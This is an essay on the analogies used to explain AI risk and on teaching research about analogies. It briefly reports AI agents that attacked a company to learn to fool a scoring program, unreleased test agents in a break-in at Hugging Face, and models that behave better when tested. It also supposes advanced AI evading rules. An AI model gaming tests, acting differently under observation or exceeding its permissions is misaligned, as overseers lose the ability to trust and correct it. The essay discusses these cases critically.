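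Two of the 55 comparisons in his list describe AI as a pollutant, one because of the energy it uses and the other because of the false text it spreads, but neither is about extinction.

Maas writes that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair if the metaphor only illustrates an idea, but an argument for a law that relies on the metaphor can be wrong.

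### Taxes, treaties and certificates

Comparing AI to pollution suggests taxes and liability, comparing it to nuclear weapons suggests treaties, and comparing it to aircraft suggests certification. A remedy will work for AI only if the conditions that make it work in the familiar case also hold for AI.

| Comparison | Remedy it suggests | What the remedy depends on | Where AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
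| Pollution | Taxes and liability | Harm that someone can measure, and a polluter who can pay for it | A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties with inspections | Materials that are scarce and hard to make | Better methods reduce the number of chips needed |
| Aircraft | Certification before use | Danger that begins when the product goes into service | Systems can do harm while developers are still testing them |

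Liability works well for ordinary damage. If a company's software wrongly keeps someone in jail, a court can order compensation, and the company has a reason to be more careful next time. But a court can't collect more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. On average, the damage is $100 billion, but the company would pay only $1 billion (1% of its worth), a hundredth of the cost it imposes on others. After extinction, no court would be left to make the company pay anything. A government could charge for the risk in advance, but it would first have to estimate the risk.

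Treaties on nuclear weapons depend on inspectors who keep track of enriched uranium and plutonium. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, so this part of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is useful. But the amount of uranium needed to make a bomb stays roughly the same, while AI researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If the computing needed for a given system halved each year, a fixed limit would, after five years, permit systems that would have needed 32 times the limit at the start. Maas gives a precedent from the 1990s, when US export rules for "high-performance computers" assumed the technology would change far more slowly than it did. A treaty on AI chips would need regularly updated limits.

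Certification comes before the first passengers board. Maas warns that rules for products miss dangers that arise during development. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the agents were unreleased models in a test, so certification at release would have come too late. Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses might be a better comparison, because they apply while the work is under way.

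A remedy can also fail because people can't carry it out in the new case. Security researchers often publish the flaws they find in software so its makers can fix them. Some people have used this practice to argue for publishing AI research that others could misuse. But when an AI system makes fraud or propaganda easier, the weakness is in society, and a software update can't fix it.

Even a single word can suggest a policy. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, notes that calling AI development a "race" emphasises speed and may favour quick wins over caution. The word describes the pressure on companies fairly well, but a listener may conclude that the sensible thing is to win, when all the competitors might be better off agreeing to slow down.

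### A critic who distrusts all of them

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is wary of any article for the public that says "AI is like X". In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), he points out that "computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations. Machines took over the job and its name, but replacing those people was a tiny part of how the machines changed work. Anyone who had predicted the future of computers from the name would have missed most of those changes.

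Barak's most convincing example is the "stochastic parrot", a popular term for a language model that strings words together without knowing what they mean. He compares two versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020. The larger version predicted the next piece of a text with a probability of roughly 18%, compared with 14% for the smaller one, so it was only slightly better at imitating text. Yet it got 94% of three-digit subtractions right, while the smaller version got 9%. The parrot comparison conveys something true about how developers trained these models, but misleads people about what the models can do.

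Barak is equally critical of some alarming comparisons. Comparing AI to a cleverer species suggests that minds can be ranked on one scale, the way ratings rank chess players. Even mathematicians can't be ranked this way, because each can prove things that others can't. He also doubts that intelligent machines must have agency just because intelligence and agency evolved together in people.

His objection to the King Midas analogy is weaker. He considers the pursuit of a badly chosen measure a familiar problem with familiar solutions, such as stopping training early. Three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked a company mainly to learn how to fool a scoring program, so these solutions are evidently not always enough.

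Barak doubts that a very intelligent AI would turn everything into paperclips. He compares doing so to people burning all the fossil fuels in the Earth, and predicts that "AIs will be smarter than that." But people have known for decades that burning fossil fuels is dangerous, and they still burn enormous amounts. If anything, the comparison suggests that understanding a danger isn't enough to make someone stop.

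He recommends saying "This aspect of AI is like X". With that wording, "AI is like pollution" becomes "AI companies, like polluters, impose risks on people who have no say". The sentence is a little longer, but the listener knows which part of the comparison to use.

### Critics who ask whom the story serves

Other scholars object more to the catastrophe story itself than to the comparisons. Bareis and colleagues argue that AI companies benefit when people believe their products could become all-powerful, because this belief raises the companies' value and wins them attention. They add that politicians and the public have limited attention, so time spent on a speculative future leaves less for present problems.

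The companies may well benefit from the story, but it could still be true. The evidence about who promotes it is also mixed, and powerful people who stand to gain from AI often prefer that nobody mention catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have helped to put existential risk at the centre of US policy. But Andreessen has published a long essay dismissing the danger, and Vance told an AI summit in Paris in 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

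Almost none of the 81 papers in the review discuss the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. An explanation that leaves these out makes AI seem like the weather, which nobody makes or can stop. The pollution analogy does better because it starts with a company that makes decisions. But the review covers only academic papers found in a September 2024 search, so it doesn't show how often campaigners and journalists leave out the same things.

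Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and found it largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the laws and the veto are public record. The headline experiments described earlier also showed no consistent distraction. Still, the researchers accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

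### What people picture without a comparison

Barnett and Barak both prefer direct arguments about AI to most comparisons. But listeners who are given no comparison may supply their own. Maas notes that people have told stories about intelligent machines for centuries and made films about them for decades. A speaker who avoids analogies may therefore leave the audience thinking of the *Terminator*, which is a worse analogy than most of those Barak rejects.

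Some people who collect AI analogies recommend using several, because no earlier technology resembles AI in all the ways that matter to a government. Each analogy can lead people to a different question. Nuclear weapons can lead them to ask who controls the scarce materials, electricity who can afford access, and climate change who is watching the whole system. Someone who uses only the nuclear analogy may never ask about access.

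The differences can be as informative as the similarities. Engineers understood electric current when they wired people's homes, and current has no goals. Climate scientists agree on the main cause of warming, while AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Working through several comparisons this way suits a committee with a month to write a report, but it raises more questions than it answers and takes too long for a speaker with three minutes.

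### Saying where the comparison breaks

Science teachers face much the same problem, and education researchers have tested some ways to fix it. Shawn Glynn and his colleagues developed a routine called Teaching-With-Analogies, which CSUN's *Science Teaching Series* describes in six steps.

1. Introduce the target.
2. Remind students of the source.
3. Identify the relevant features of both.
4. Match the similar parts.
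5. Say where the comparison breaks down.
6. Draw conclusions.

The order makes sense because students hear the limits before they draw conclusions. In speeches about AI, the limits often come at the end or only when somebody asks.

There is good evidence that people need help matching an analogy to a problem. *Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) describes a classic experiment in which participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads. In the original experiments, about 10% of people solved the problem without the story and about 30% solved it after reading the story. The figure rose to about 75% when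 the experimenter hinted that the story might help, so many people knew the right analogy but didn't use it until prompted.

The evidence that stating an analogy's limits helps is less clear. Gray and Holyoak recommend stating them to prevent misconceptions, according to BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?*. But Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, found that medical students kept making mistakes that came from analogies even when teachers and textbooks had stressed the limits.

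Students can know how an analogy differs from the real thing without having worked out the consequences. For example, teachers often compare blood vessels to household pipes. Students who knew that vessels stretch and pipes don't still explained resistance to blood flow almost entirely by the vessel's width, as they would for a pipe, and overlooked the effects of stretching and of the heart's beat. Similarly, students who compared a failing heart to an overstretched balloon concluded that stretching causes the failure, but the heart gets bigger because it is failing.

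This suggests that a speaker who points out a difference between AI and the thing it is compared to should also state the consequence. "AI isn't exactly like smoke" is true, but it doesn't help listeners see which conclusion to avoid. A speaker could instead say, "Smoke doesn't try to get around the rules, so rules that work for smoke may fail for AI."

In four experiments, Donnelly and McDaniel, in *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, found that people who read an analogy did better on questions that required inferences, but worse on basic facts, than people who read a literal explanation. Encouraging inferences is helpful in a science class, where the teacher knows which ones are right, but an analogy for superintelligence may make people just as ready to draw inferences that nobody can check.

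### Bridges and second analogies

Many students don't believe that a table pushes up on a book. They accept that a spring pushes back on a hand, but see no connection between a spring and a table. A bridging analogy is a case between the two. *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies* gives the sequence as a hand on a spring, a book on a flexible table, and a book on a solid table.

Brown and Clement (1987) interviewed 21 high school students, 14 of whom thought the table exerted no upward force. They divided the 14 into two matched groups. One group read an explanation that used bridging analogies, and the other read a more standard explanation with examples. The first group did significantly better on the original problem and on new ones, and found their explanation easier to understand and believe. The study was very small, with about seven students in each group.

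*Using Bridging Analogies and Anchoring Intuitions to Deal with Students' Preconceptions* (Clement, 1993) later reported much larger gains in three areas of mechanics from lessons with bridging analogies than from ordinary lessons. The lessons with analogies also included demonstrations and class discussion, so we don't know how much the analogies themselves contributed.

The main weakness of the pollution analogy is that pollution doesn't respond to inspectors the way an AI system might. A speaker could reduce this problem by moving through cases that each differ only a little from the last. They could start with smoke, then describe Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were programmed to pollute less when they detected a test, and end with an AI system that learns to behave better during tests without any engineer programming it to.

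However, physicists know that the table pushes up, whereas nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave. A series of small steps can lead an audience to a false conclusion as easily as to a true one, so a speaker who uses a bridge should say which steps have happened. Volkswagen's cars did cheat, and some AI models have done something similar, but no one has seen an AI system cheat to escape human control for good.

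Spiro and colleagues propose a different repair, correcting one analogy with another. Teachers compare the force-producing parts of a muscle to a rowing crew. This explains the pulling, but it wrongly suggests that all the parts pull in time and leaves out that a muscle fibre narrows as it lengthens. A woven finger trap, which narrows when pulled, could show the narrowing. The case for this method is less well tested than the case against single analogies because it rests on a detailed example, not a trial comparing students who learned in different ways.

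The medical students also differed from a general audience because they needed to treat patients. Spiro and colleagues accept that simpler explanations are fine for people who won't study a subject further. A second analogy is probably worth the time only when the first would lead the audience to a seriously wrong conclusion.

None of these methods guarantees a good analogy. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined teaching plans by 75 graduate teaching assistants who had taken a course on designing analogies. Most followed the steps, but some still produced analogies that treated the subject as if it were human and didn't address the problem. Because chatbots talk, people explaining AI will probably find it even harder to avoid treating their subject as human.

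### A pollution analogy, rewritten

Suppose a speaker says this:

> AI is like pollution. Companies will keep releasing dangerous systems until they ruin the planet for everyone, unless we make them pay for the damage.

These two sentences contain all the errors described above. "Will" turns a possibility into a certainty and leaves out the disagreement among researchers. The picture hides the premise that harm from AI builds up until it ruins the planet. The last part borrows the usual remedy for pollution, though nobody could pay for damage on that scale. A more accurate version might be:

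> Like a company that pollutes, an AI company keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm, so it may take risks that the public wouldn't accept. Some researchers think those risks include human extinction, while others doubt it, and nobody can measure the chance. Unlike smoke, an advanced AI system might try to get around the rules, so fining companies for damage may not be enough.

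The original has 25 words and the rewrite has 71, which take about 10 and 28 seconds to say at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. The rewrite is also less forceful. The original has a villain, a disaster and a solution, while the rewrite mentions that experts disagree and ends with doubt about the obvious solution. Some listeners may find this more trustworthy, but the AI Impacts poll suggests that objections without replies can cancel out an argument's effect.

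Some of the extra length comes from mentioning extinction, which requires a sentence about who believes it and how uncertain it is. A speaker with only 10 seconds could make a smaller claim:

> AI companies, like polluters, keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. Unlike smoke, though, advanced AI might get around our rules.

This version has 24 words, one fewer than the original. It leaves out extinction, so a listener wouldn't learn why some researchers are so worried. But every claim in it is defensible, and someone who wants to know what the risk is can ask.

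### Choosing an argument for its audience

Many people who explain AI risk could choose an argument other than the one that convinced them. A researcher who started to worry because of the comparison with evolution might talk about pollution instead because her audience finds it easier. Teachers often do this, and a physicist who learned about forces from equations isn't being dishonest when she explains them with a spring. Brown and Clement conclude that examples teachers find compelling may not be at all illuminating for students.

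But the physicist believes the explanation with the spring is correct, and the researcher should believe her explanation too. If she thinks AI companies have bad incentives, she can honestly use pollution to explain them, even if something else worries her more. If she also thinks the real danger is a system that no fine could restrain, she shouldn't use pollution to win support for fines, because she would be recommending a remedy she expects to fail.

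Michael Nielsen set a good example of changing arguments honestly. He stopped leading with loss of control partly to keep his listeners, but he also believes the argument he now uses, and he is open about the change.

The researcher can also misrepresent her own reasons. Saying "What worries me is that companies don't bear the full cost" would be misleading if she had barely thought about companies before writing the talk. She could instead say "One reason to worry is that companies don't bear the full cost," which is a claim about AI rather than about her. If a listener finds a flaw in the pollution argument and she is just as worried as before, she should say so and explain her main reason. Otherwise the listener is spending time on an argument that has no effect on what the researcher believes.

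A habit that is honest for one speaker can still mislead an audience when many speakers share it. Suppose twenty campaigners were each convinced by a different argument, but they all use the one that did best in a poll. A voter who hears it from all of them may think that twenty people independently found it convincing. The voter also never hears the other arguments, some of which may be better.

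Every short explanation leaves something out. A reasonable test of an omission is whether including the missing part would change what the listener does. It does no harm to tell a child that her aunt's job is to try to stop AI companies from making a mess. But a legislator about to vote on fines for AI companies needs to know that an advanced system might get around the rules, and that nobody could collect a fine after the worst outcome.
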